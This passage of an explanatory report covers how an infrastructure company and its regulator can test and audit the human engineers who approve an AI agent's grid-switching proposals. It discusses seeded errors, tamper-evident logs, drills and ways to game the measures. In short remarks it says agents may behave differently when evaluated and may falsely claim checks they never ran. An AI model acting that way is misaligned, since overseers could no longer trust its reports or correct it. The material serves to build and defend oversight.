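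This method tests only whether the screener recognises a threat on the screen. Undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint and can give a much worse result. In 2015, ABC News reported that US government testers had got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The distributor also needs both kinds of test: seeded errors on the engineer's screen, and witnessed drills that continue until the equipment is safe.

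#### How many seeded errors a company needs

An engineer who misses 5% of faults has a 95% chance of catching any one seeded error and a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. That chance first drops below 5% at 59 errors, where it is 4.8%. So if an engineer catches all 59, the company can claim with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%. The same calculation with 0.99ⁿ gives 299 seeded errors for a miss rate below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of seeded errors needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate the company wants to rule out.

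If the engineer misses one or two, the company needs a larger test to support the same claim:

| Misses in the test | Seeded errors needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose one row before the test. If it keeps adding seeded errors until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

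A small test can also be unfair to good engineers. An engineer who misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching all 59 in the test. If the company instead uses 124 seeded errors and allows up to two misses, her chance of passing rises to 55%.

These numbers assume that the seeded errors are independent and representative. Catching 59 copies of the same fault shows only that an engineer can recognise that fault. The score also depends heavily on which faults are seeded. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. A company could largely determine its score by choosing the faults, so someone outside the shift should set the mix of faults beforehand and report the results for each type separately.

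#### How common the faults should be

People miss more faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers doing a simplified baggage-screening task missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half of the proposals are faulty will therefore make engineers look better than they are on an ordinary shift.

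A realistic test takes time. If 1 proposal in 20 contains a seeded error and each review takes three minutes, the distributor needs an hour of review per seeded error. An engineer would need 59 hours of review to support a claim that their miss rate is below 5%, and 299 hours to support one below 1%. The distributor could collect 59 hours per engineer over several months, but collecting 299 hours from each is impractical. If safety depends on a miss rate below 1%, the distributor should rely on an independent safeguard instead.

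Showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 seeded errors, which is much more manageable. That rate also matches the tenfold risk reduction that process plants may claim for a person who responds to an alarm.

#### Seeding a live control room

A seeded error in a live control room looks like a real command, so the gateway has to detect it and discard it if the engineer approves it. The gateway identifies the error by a marker that the engineer must not be able to see and the agent must not be able to read or copy. As soon as the engineer decides, the screen should show that the proposal was a test, before she phones a crew or changes something else because of it.

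The company should never falsify live readings, because an engineer who believes a false reading may act on it through other controls. It should also pause planting test errors during storms, when a three-minute test can delay a real repair.

There is still a small risk that the gateway fails to discard a seeded command. For switching, the distributor should therefore use only faults that would do no harm if they reached the substation, such as a command to close a switch that is already closed. It can test dangerous faults on a simulator. The maintenance queue is easier to test, because the distributor can correct a seeded change hours before any crew acts on it.

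Engineers know they are on a simulator, which may make them more careful. The distributor can estimate this effect by seeding the same harmless faults in the simulator and the live control room. If engineers catch 90% on the simulator and 70% live, they would probably also catch fewer dangerous faults live than on the simulator.

Live seeding also changes what it measures. Seeded errors make faults less rare, which may keep engineers alert. That is a benefit, but the measured miss rate then applies only while the seeding continues.

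#### When staff learn to spot the tests

Engineers will notice if every seeded error has the same odd timestamp or involves the same substation. They may then catch the seeded errors without getting better at catching real faults. The company should write new seeded errors regularly and base them on faults that agents actually make. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, most faults began as wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. A realistic seeded error might therefore be a claim that a line is isolated when the switch positions on the same screen show it isn't.

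It also helps to put several sound proposals between seeded errors, because an engineer who has just caught one may check the next proposal more carefully than usual.

The best check is to compare how often engineers catch seeded errors with how often they catch real faults. Suppose that over a year they caught 95% of the seeded errors. They also rejected 12 proposals with real faults, but approved another 8 that the company later found to be faulty. They therefore caught at most 60% of the real faults, and fewer if some remain undiscovered. Either the seeded errors are too easy to spot or the engineers recognise them as tests.

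Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend seeded errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data for performance reviews. An engineer who expects this has a reason to refuse anything unusual, which would raise both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The company should report both rates and tell staff in advance how it will use the results.

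### Losing the skill to judge

Mitchell and colleagues also argue more broadly that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, people get less practice, but they are still expected to handle the unusual cases that need the most skill. At the distributor, engineers who rarely plan switching sequences themselves will gradually get worse at judging the agent's, and new engineers may never learn to judge them well.

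Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve confident summaries without checking them, developers may end up training the agent to write more confident summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

Their position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence varies in quality. Research on conventional automation goes back decades, but much of the evidence on AI agents consists of users' own accounts and early experiments. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that a control engineer loses her judgement. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code. But the study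 took about two hours, so it can't show what happens to their skills over years.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a longer plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people need judgement to use explanations, which can be wrong.

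An infrastructure company can measure its own staff without settling this debate. It should measure fatigue and loss of skill separately, because they have different remedies. If engineers catch 90% of seeded errors at the start of a shift and 60% at the end, they need breaks or fewer proposals to review. If their score at the start of a shift falls from 90% to 70% over a year, rest won't help. They probably need more practice, unless the agent's errors have become harder to spot.

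To rule out that second explanation, the distributor should also have engineers plan switching sequences on the simulator without the agent. It can compare their error rate with the rate before deployment, but only if it tested them then.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that companies rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. For example, the distributor might run one quiet shift in ten without the agent. It would lose some of the time the agent saves, but its engineers would get practice running the network by hand, which they have to do if the agent fails.

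### The charge that oversight shifts blame

Some critics argue that mandatory human oversight is a fiction that protects organisations. Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Wilson, Swana and colleagues take up the argument in *Humanwashing* (2026) and compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

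Green argues that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors. If a rule requires human review anyway, an organisation can adopt a flawed algorithm, present the reviewer as the safeguard, and blame the reviewer when the algorithm causes harm. Green writes that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

Suppose the distributor's agent proposes a step that electrocutes a line worker. The log records that an engineer approved it at four in the morning with six other proposals waiting. The company can truthfully say that a qualified person authorised the step. The company would have found it harder to deflect blame if the agent had acted alone, so adding the engineer may have protected the company more than the line worker.

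Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". This gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process, although the UK regulator insists that the person's input be meaningful.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when it wasn't. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't always help, but a reviewer who makes routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents a rare fatal one.

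Measuring oversight answers part of the criticism, because the company can no longer assume that review works. Suppose the distributor's tests show that engineers miss 20% of faults, and that 5 in 1,000 proposals are faulty. The distributor then knows that about 1 faulty step per 1,000 proposals will get through. If it keeps the agent at the approval level anyway, the manager who signed the level sheet has accepted that risk. After an accident, an investigator can ask why the manager accepted it, as well as why the engineer approved the faulty step.

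Green proposes something similar. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and would subject that justification to public review.

An overseer who scores well on a test may still lack something she needs to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Seeded errors mainly test knowledge. An engineer may catch every one on the simulator and still hesitate to stop the real agent if her manager punished the last person who did.

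Faas and colleagues also found in workshops that the task itself can wear down motivation. They gave participants 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A company that gives its engineers a task like this can't fairly blame them for the errors they miss.

Test results can also give the distributor a new way to shift blame. If it keeps a score for each engineer, it may cite an engineer's low score after an accident, even though it knew the score and kept her on the shift. It should therefore have to record what it did about each poor result.

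The results also create a legal risk for the company. If it knew before an accident that its engineers missed one fault in five, a court may treat that knowledge as evidence against it. This gives companies a reason not to test their engineers unless a regulator requires it.

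## What a regulator can inspect

Companies have reasons to avoid testing their overseers, so a regulator has to check for itself. In a few days at the distributor, an inspector can find out whether the written levels match what the agent can do, whether an engineer had a real chance to stop a particular action, and how the night shift performs when the agent goes wrong. The steps below are a suggested order for the visit, not an official procedure.

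### Checking the register against live permissions

The distributor should keep a register of its agents, with the oversight level of each action class and the version of the level sheet in force. The inspector watches an administrator export the current permissions of every account the agents use, then compares them with the register. ASD's ACSC recommends that organisations regularly make this comparison themselves and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the register.

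The worst finding would be an agent that has permissions but no entry in the register, because nobody has assigned it a level. The inspector may also find a permission that exceeds an agent's assigned level, such as one that lets it send switching commands without going through the gateway. The inspector can test for this on a copy of the system.

A company could remove an awkward permission the day before the visit and restore it the day after. The inspector should therefore ask for every change to the agents' permissions over the past year and match each one to an approved version of the level sheet.

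### Reconstructing past actions

The inspector then picks about 20 past switching steps and works out who knew what and when. The sample should come from the substations' own records, because the agent's log may be missing steps, and it should include steps from the worst storm of the year. The inspector should separately sample proposals that engineers refused or let expire, because these never reached a substation and so won't be in its records.

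Suppose a complete, unaltered log entry shows that the agent proposed opening a switch at 03:41:07, an engineer's account approved it at 03:41:52, and the gateway sent the command one second later. The entry would look the same if the engineer's screen had frozen ten minutes earlier or if the stop function had been out of order that night.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can work out the right answer from the record's contents. No such procedure exists if two situations leave identical records but have different answers. Protecting the log from tampering doesn't help, because the log never contained the fact needed to tell the two situations apart.

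According to Janssen, a regulator can answer this kind of question from a record only if the record labels events with the relevant legal category, such as "personal data" or "outside recipient". The record must also show the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority at that moment or where a piece of information came from. The table adapts his four test questions to infrastructure.

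| Question | What a plain log shows | What the record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | The agent sent a file | The file held customers' medical details, and the recipient was outside the company |
| Could a person have intervened? | The command went out at 03:41:53 | Who could stop it, whether the stop function worked, and how many seconds they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a confidential file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
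| Was a sub-agent's authority valid? | The sub-agent used its access | Who granted the access, for which tasks, when it expired, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

The information barrier matters most in finance. In Janssen's example, the rules permit one agent to read about a confidential deal and another to message the trading desk. A breach occurs only if the message passes on what the first agent read.

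Janssen is right that a regulator can't use a log to establish facts the log omits, but this is close to a truism. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs omit such facts. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain both elements. He has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases from a plain log, a log with sources, or a fully labelled record, but he hasn't run it yet.

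An inspector can also combine several records, since a maintenance log might show that the stop function was out of order even if the agent's log doesn't. Janssen points out that a record can meet his criterion and still be false, because a company may label events wrongly or leave some out.

### Evidence for each action

Companies often have more evidence about an agent's model than about what the agent did. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that checks on the model suit software that classifies documents but not agents, which do harm through particular actions. For example, an agent might read data, export it and then delete the original. Each action could pass an evaluation on its own, even though the sequence is typical of data theft.

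Sirkkavaara therefore wants a record of whether each consequential action was permitted, sent to a person, or denied, and why. If the decision rests on a risk score, the record should include the score's uncertainty. A risk of 0.4 is much more informative if the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.45 than if it is 0.15 to 0.85. He is promoting his own open-source tool, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool.

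In the example, each of the three actions looks harmless by itself, so their records need a shared task number that lets an inspector read them as a sequence.

Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more fundamental question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Sirkkavaara answered that outsiders can't check the company's justification without seeing what the agent did with the permissions. Both are right, so the inspector should read the ratings behind each level alongside the action records.

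### What a useful record holds

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields specified in compliance guidance: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a tamper-evident timestamp. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging the agent's inputs, its tool calls and the plans it rejected. Neither list includes what the overseer saw or how long she had to act, the facts an inspector most needs to judge oversight.

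For one of the distributor's switching steps, a useful record would hold:

- the task and step numbers, the agent's version, and any other agent that passed on the task
- the action class, the level in force, and whether the conditions for that level held
- the readings and files the agent used, with their sources
- what the engineer's screen showed, and how old the readings on it were
- the engineer's account, and her switching authorisation at that moment
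- the times when the proposal appeared, she opened it, she decided, and the command left the gateway
- the last moment at which a stop command would have worked, and whether the stop function was available
- the gateway's check and its result
- the switch position afterwards, as the substation reported it.

The software should write each part of the record as the event happens. If the company assembles the record at the end of the task, it has to reconstruct what the engineer saw, and may do so in its own favour.

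### Keeping the record intact

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends restricting who can write to the log and using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The distributor's gateway and substations should write the records, and the agent should have no write access. The administrator who maintains the agent shouldn't be able to delete them. The inspector can test both restrictions by logging in to each account and trying to change an entry.

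A hash chain is a common way to expose tampering. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone later changes entry 500, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 501.

But a person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries. The distributor can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. The regulator then holds 365 short fingerprints a year and no confidential data, and if anyone rewrites entries that a fingerprint covers, the log will no longer match it.

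A hash chain doesn't show that the entries are true or that every event was recorded. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* therefore asks whether a log stays complete and fast under real load. At the distributor, the heaviest load comes during storms, when the records matter most. The inspector can check completeness by comparing the number of commands the substations received from the gateway with the number in the log. If the substations received 212 during a storm and the log contains 209, three went unrecorded.

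### Volume and confidentiality

ASD's ACSC warns that agents' long reasoning chains and large amounts of context produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. Suppose the distributor's agent makes 200 proposals a day and each record takes 5 megabytes because it includes the network diagram. Two years of records would take about 730 gigabytes. These would be cheap to store, but nobody could read them all. The distributor could save space by storing the diagram once and recording only the changes.

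A searchable log helps the inspector more than a longer one. If the log has the right fields, the inspector can retrieve every approval made on readings more than a minute old. Janssen predicts that logging more without adding labels and relations will help less and less with the questions that remain unanswered.

The same records may also reveal weak points in the network, which customers depend on medical equipment, and how fast each engineer works. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and describe how the logging that makes an agent accountable can also become surveillance. They suggest layering the records, restricting access by role, and disclosing only the relevant parts.

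The distributor could give the inspector the times and decisions for every step, with codes in place of engineers' names, and open the full records only for a sample of steps. The inspector has to choose the sample, because otherwise the distributor could use confidentiality to withhold the records from its worst night.

Some of the relevant logs may belong to a supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK financial rule for outsourced IT, under which a firm must ensure that it, its auditors and the regulator can get access to the supplier's data and premises. An infrastructure company should write the same access rights into its contract before it buys an agent, while it still has bargaining power.

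### Rosters, seeded errors and a stop drill

The regulator can then compare the staff roster with the request log for the busiest hours. Suppose the log shows 42 approvals between two and three in the morning, when the roster lists one engineer because her colleague had gone home ill. If a proper review takes three minutes, all 42 would take 126 minutes, so she can't have reviewed them all properly. The roster also shows a simpler breach, because the level sheet allows approval only with two authorised engineers on duty. Switching should have moved from approval to advice when the second engineer left.

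The inspector should ask for all seeded-error test results since the last visit, including abandoned tests and refusals of sound proposals, and for an explanation of any missing month. The inspector also checks who chose the errors, whether there were enough of them to support the claimed miss rate, and what the company did about poor results.

For the stop drill, the inspector picks the night and draws a fault that the company's staff haven't seen. The crew on the roster takes the test on the simulator and must meet the pass mark already in the level sheet. Engineers are likely to be more alert than usual with an inspector in the building, so a failure is strong evidence of a problem, but a pass doesn't show that they would do as well on an ordinary night.

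### Interviewing engineers alone

Managers and engineers may describe the same control room differently, so the inspector should interview several engineers separately, without a manager present. The inspector can ask each engineer about specific events, such as when she last stopped the agent and what her manager said afterwards. The inspector can also ask which proposals she approves without opening the diagram, and what she would do if the screen froze. If the engineers all answer that last question differently, the written procedure isn't guiding them.

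Interviews can reveal false records that look perfect on paper. A 2005 report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that some guards at the department's sites had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received. An inspector who read only the rosters would have counted them as trained.

Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team because a manager can often guess which of a dozen engineers complained, so the inspector should use a complaint as a lead and look for separate evidence before reporting it. An engineer's account also needs checking because she may say what she thinks will keep the agent or get rid of it.

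### Attention and stated reasons

A log can show that the network diagram was open for two minutes, but not whether the engineer looked at it or understood it. Better logging won't solve this. Eye tracking would show where she looked, but in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, gaze didn't reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones. The inspector has to infer attention from results, such as how many seeded errors the engineers catch.

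The agent's stated reasons have a similar limit. As Reed and colleagues point out, a language model's explanation of its decision need not be true, so even an unaltered reasoning trace is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

The trace is still worth keeping because an inspector can check some of its claims. ASD's ACSC recommends flagging discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the agent writes that it confirmed a line was isolated but the tool log contains no query to the substation, the claim is false. A logged query confirms that the agent made the check, but its decision may still have depended on something else.

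ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. An inspector who sees the agent respond well in the simulator should compare that response with records of how it handled similar faults in live operation.

### Grid reliability audits as a model

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid and enforces them with six Regional Entities, listed in its *2025 ERO Enterprise CMEP Implementation Plan* (2024). Companies have to produce evidence for each requirement, such as logs, voice recordings or staff certificates. Between audits, they may have to certify their own compliance, and they can report their own breaches.

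The *2026 CMEP IP* from Texas RE, the Regional Entity for much of Texas, describes the annual plan that sets priorities for this monitoring. Texas RE weighs each priority against the risks at each company. According to its *2026 CMEP IP Update*, the plan now has an additional priority: insufficient or ineffective use of operating instructions, the commands that control-room staff give to change or preserve the state of the grid.

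Penalties also depend on risk. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves standards together with violation risk factors and severity levels, as an order in the Federal Register (2026) shows. The risk factor reflects how much a breach could endanger the grid, and the severity level reflects how far the company fell short of the standard. An AI regulator could use the same approach to treat an unapproved switching command more seriously than a late outage notice.

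Two other features would transfer well. NPCC, the Regional Entity for the northeast, states in its plan for Québec that companies always remain responsible for compliance, so a company using an AI agent couldn't shift this duty to its supplier. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025) also covers monitoring of the compliance audits. If nobody checked the auditors, one region could become much more lenient than another.

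NERC's audit schedule would suit AI agents poorly. Its rules require an audit of transmission operators at least every three years. If a supplier updates an agent every two months, the operator will have used 18 versions in that time. The standards are also written for commands given by people. For example, under NERC's communication standard, the person who receives a spoken instruction normally repeats it back. An auditor can listen to a recording of that exchange, but an agent that sends its command directly to a switch leaves no conversation to review.

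NERC's remit is also mostly limited to the high-voltage grid, so another regulator would have to inspect a local distributor like the one in the example.

### Nuclear control rooms as a model

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing the design of nuclear control rooms, is a better model for testing people. The applicant has to show that real crews can run the plant safely with the new design. Crews work through scenarios on a simulator that reproduces the real control room's screens, procedures, noise, lighting and data delays.

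The guide contains several safeguards against a flattering result:

- The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, although they may work for the same company.
- The crews must represent the plant's ordinary staff. The applicant should avoid designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews known as good performers.
- The tests cover minimum staffing and the handover between shifts.
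- The applicant specifies the scenarios and pass marks in advance. The NRC won't accept a plan to develop the detailed method later.

The validation team records whether the crew succeeds, its workload, the time it spends on secondary tasks such as finding the right screen, and how well its picture of the plant matches the plant's real condition. At the distributor, a tester could pause the simulator and ask the engineer which lines are live. This comes closer to measuring understanding than any log does, but it covers only the test.

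The main difficulty is that an agent changes more often than a control room. NUREG-0711 allows an applicant to skip the full validation for a minor change that should have little effect on workload or errors. With a language model, even a small change to the instructions can produce a new kind of mistake, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Idaho National Laboratory describes how to apply verification and validation throughout the design process. The distributor could run the full set of scenarios before first use and a shorter set after every update.

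The simulator has to run the actual agent as well as a model of the physical network. The team should repeat important scenarios because the agent may respond differently each time.

All this is expensive, so a regulator should require it only where errors can do serious harm. The NRC has moved in this direction for new reactors. Its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* includes guidance that focuses human-factors reviews on the aspects of a design most important to safety. For the distributor, the same approach would mean full validation for switching and little more than a software test for outage notices.

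### How companies can game the measures

Guard drills at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, show how a test can lose its value when details leak beforehand. The site held a drill on 26 June 2003 to obtain realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Shortly before the drill, two guards saw computer simulations of all four scenarios, which compromised the test. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the Inspector General's report on earlier years, when leaked details included the building and wall that the mock attackers would target.

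The guards' employer, which had money at stake, received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for a period that included the drill, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. An executive replied that the two guards were standing in for absent supervisors, who had already reviewed the same material.

A test can also leak without a plan to cheat. After intruders breached Y-12 in July 2012, federal inspectors prepared a written test for the guards. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that a copy was found in a patrol vehicle the day before the test. The papers included the inspectors' interview sheet, according to Oak Ridge Today's *WSI re-assigns Y-12 security director after test questions found in patrol vehicle* (2012). The inspectors had sent the test out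 for an accuracy check, and the DOE Office of Inspector General found that it then reached staff who weren't authorised to see it. The office found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but questioned the credibility of contractors who testified that nobody had intended to cheat.

The distributor's inspector faces the same problem, because only the company's engineers can confirm that a seeded fault is realistic. The inspector could have a few named engineers check 200 faults, exclude those engineers from the test, and draw 30 of the faults at random. Even if the list of 200 leaked, the crew wouldn't know which 30 to expect.

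Every measure of oversight offers some way to improve the number without improving the oversight:

| Measure | How to improve the number | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Leave proposals open before clicking | Examine individual times, and compare them with seeded-error results |
| Rejection rate | Refuse harmless proposals | Read a sample of refusals, and count refusals of sound steps |
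| Seeded-error score | Use easy faults or warn the engineers | Have an outsider choose the faults, and compare the score with real faults caught |
| Drill result | Pick the best crew, or repeat the drill until it passes | Use the rostered crew, and register every drill before it starts |
| Request load | Slow the agent down during the visit | Compare the number of requests per fault with ordinary weeks |

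Averages are especially easy to misread. An average approval time of three minutes suggests careful review, but engineers could be approving half of the steps in 5 seconds and leaving the rest open for almost six minutes. Drill results are just as misleading when a company reports only its best one. A crew with a 50% chance of passing each drill has a 94% chance of passing at least one of four.

Reed and colleagues note that regulation can also reward companies for monitoring less. A regulator can reduce this incentive by treating a missing test as a failed one, and by penalising a poor result less if the company reported it and tightened the oversight level.

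### Who should carry out the inspection

The inspector could work for the regulator or for an outside auditor, or the company could certify itself.

| | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Knows the infrastructure, but may lack AI specialists | Strongest, although it still depends on company data | Falls on the public or on a levy, so visits are rare |
| Third-party auditor | Can specialise and compare many companies | Weaker if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Falls on the company, which allows more frequent visits |
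| Self-certification | Knows its own network and staff best | Weakest | Lowest, since the company needs the tests anyway |

Buscemi and colleagues describe the AI Act's two routes for assessing a high-risk system before it goes on sale: internal control by the provider, or assessment by an accredited outside organisation called a notified body. The Act prescribes internal control for the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. Authorities can still investigate later, but nobody outside the provider has to check the oversight arrangements before the system goes on sale.

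The main argument against relying on regulators alone is that they lack the skills. Reed and colleagues write that expertise in autonomous AI is scarce, and that checking long lists of required processes can become a box-ticking exercise for regulators. They suggest that only the major AI providers may have enough expertise to analyse risks across a whole sector, and that regulation might require them to do so. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research. Providers could reasonably supply information about their models, but a provider that assessed the distributor's oversight would be judging how a customer uses the provider's product.

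Much of the inspection requires little AI expertise. An inspector who knows control rooms can compare a roster with a queue, time a stop drill and interview an engineer. The regulator needs specialists mainly for permissions, logs and the design of seeded faults, and could share those specialists with other regulators.

Public inspectors can also file false reports. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* describes a false report by a test evaluator from the office that oversaw guard forces at US nuclear weapons sites. A second inspector should therefore have access to the raw times and recordings from each drill.

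The staffing would be manageable. If three inspectors spend five days at each company, one visit takes 15 working days of staff time. A regulator that visits each of 100 companies once every three years needs 500 working days a year, or between two and three full-time inspectors, plus time for preparation and travel. But with three years between visits, inspectors would miss most updates to an agent.

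Reed and colleagues argue for real-time supervision, with immediate access to logs and possibly the power to suspend an agent. They expect this to require automation. Real-time supervision could reveal a fault that affects many companies using the same model before any one company recognises the pattern. However, a live feed from every control room would be an attractive target for attackers. A regulator that could suspend an agent during a storm would also share responsibility for keeping the power on.

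For switching, it would be better if the company ran its own regular tests and an outside auditor witnessed a drill every year and after major updates. The company would pay the auditor, but the regulator would assign them, so auditors couldn't win more work by being lenient. The regulator would also set the pass marks and repeat a few of the audited drills unannounced. For outage notices, where mistakes are mostly a nuisance, self-certification with occasional spot checks should be enough.

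## Raising and lowering a level over time

Switching stays at the approval level on the distributor's level sheet because the evidence doesn't support a looser one. After a good year, the control-room manager will want to know what evidence would justify loosening it.

Under the usual approach, called earned autonomy, a company starts an agent at a strict level, relaxes approval requirements as the agent proves reliable, and restores them after failures. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends this for agents in general, with developers using performance data to adjust levels instead of fixing them once. ASD's ACSC likewise advises organisations to expand an agent's access and independence in phases, and to roll them back after failures. Neither gives a threshold or a trial length. ASD's ACSC leaves the people who design or run the system to decide when approval is necessary, but doesn't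 specify which role in the organisation should decide. Experts at a workshop described by Jenkins and colleagues left related questions for future research, including who may revoke an approval and what evidence would justify a new one.

### Rules for moving up and down

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit rule for an agent with a separate level for each skill. A skill moves up only if people correct a smaller share of its outputs than they did three evaluation periods earlier, that share is below a set threshold, and a person authorises the move. If the company has a validated quality score, the agent must also pass that to move up. Software automatically moves the skill back down when corrections become too frequent or requests too unfamiliar.

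Under the improvement condition, an agent that consistently needs no corrections would never move up, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The distributor should drop that condition and keep the threshold.

Corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop checking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. They recommend testing reviewers with seeded errors, so the distributor could count only the months in which its engineers passed that test. The proof of concept doesn't show whether the rule promotes the right agents, because it only used an AI judge to score written answers.

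*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar scheme at a major cloud provider, where agents repair network faults. An agent moves up a level after sustained good results on measures such as unnecessary actions and human overrides. Too many failures in one category of fault move it down for that category, and a general spike in failures can return the whole system to giving advice only. Malik, who works for Microsoft's Azure Networking, reports that agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without people, but gives no thresholds or incident counts, so outsiders can't check the result. The design also requires every action to be reversible, which the distributor can't promise for a switching action that puts voltage on a line where a crew is working.

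A company can also loosen a level without renaming it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats any change as a promotion if it lets an agent do something consequential that it couldn't do before. Under this rule, the distributor would need new evidence if it widened the voltage band, even if it still called the level "supervision".

### What 300 faultless sequences show

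Suppose the agent has proposed 300 switching sequences in a year without an error, and the manager wants to move switching to supervision. That is a lot by the standards of the field. *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), a U.S. Department of Energy report on conventional automatic restoration, drew on 266 operations at five utilities.

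The safety manager should first ask whether "faultless" describes the network or the agent. If engineers refused four bad steps during the year, the network's record is clean, but the agent still proposed four bad steps that would have gone ahead under supervision.

If all 300 proposals really were sound, the distributor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such sequences are faulty. The manager then has a fair argument, because the agent appears to do better than engineers working alone. In the earlier example, those engineers made 15 wrong steps in every 10,000, so about 1.8% of their twelve-step sequences would contain a mistake.

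But the claim covers only sequences like those in the sample. If 294 of the sampled sequences came on ordinary days and 6 during storms, the 6 successes are compatible with a storm failure rate as high as 39%. Storms bring several faults at once, missing sensor readings, and crews in places that the maintenance system doesn't list.

A count of individual successes can also miss failures that arise only when many cases occur at once. Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco was one such failure, and a longer record of isolated crossings wouldn't have revealed it.

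### Getting evidence from storms

The distributor can collect storm evidence safely by running the agent in the background, where it records what it would have proposed while engineers plan and switch as usual. The US utility DTE is taking a similar approach to conventional restoration software for all 3,300 of its feeders, the lines that supply local areas. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), DTE uses real faults and checks the software's functions in order, with isolation and restoration in advisory mode. The distributor has to compare the agent's proposals with the engineers' choices one step at a time, because once an engineer chooses differently, the rest of the agent's plan no longer fits the network.

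A simulator can produce 300 storm sequences in days, including some with failed sensors or wrong crew locations. But if all 300 are based on five past storms, they repeat the same weather and equipment damage, and provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases. The simulator also contains only the problems built into it. The distributor should also run ordinary faults in the simulator and compare the results with the agent's record in live operation. If the agent does better in the simulator, its simulated storm results probably overstate how well it would handle a real storm.

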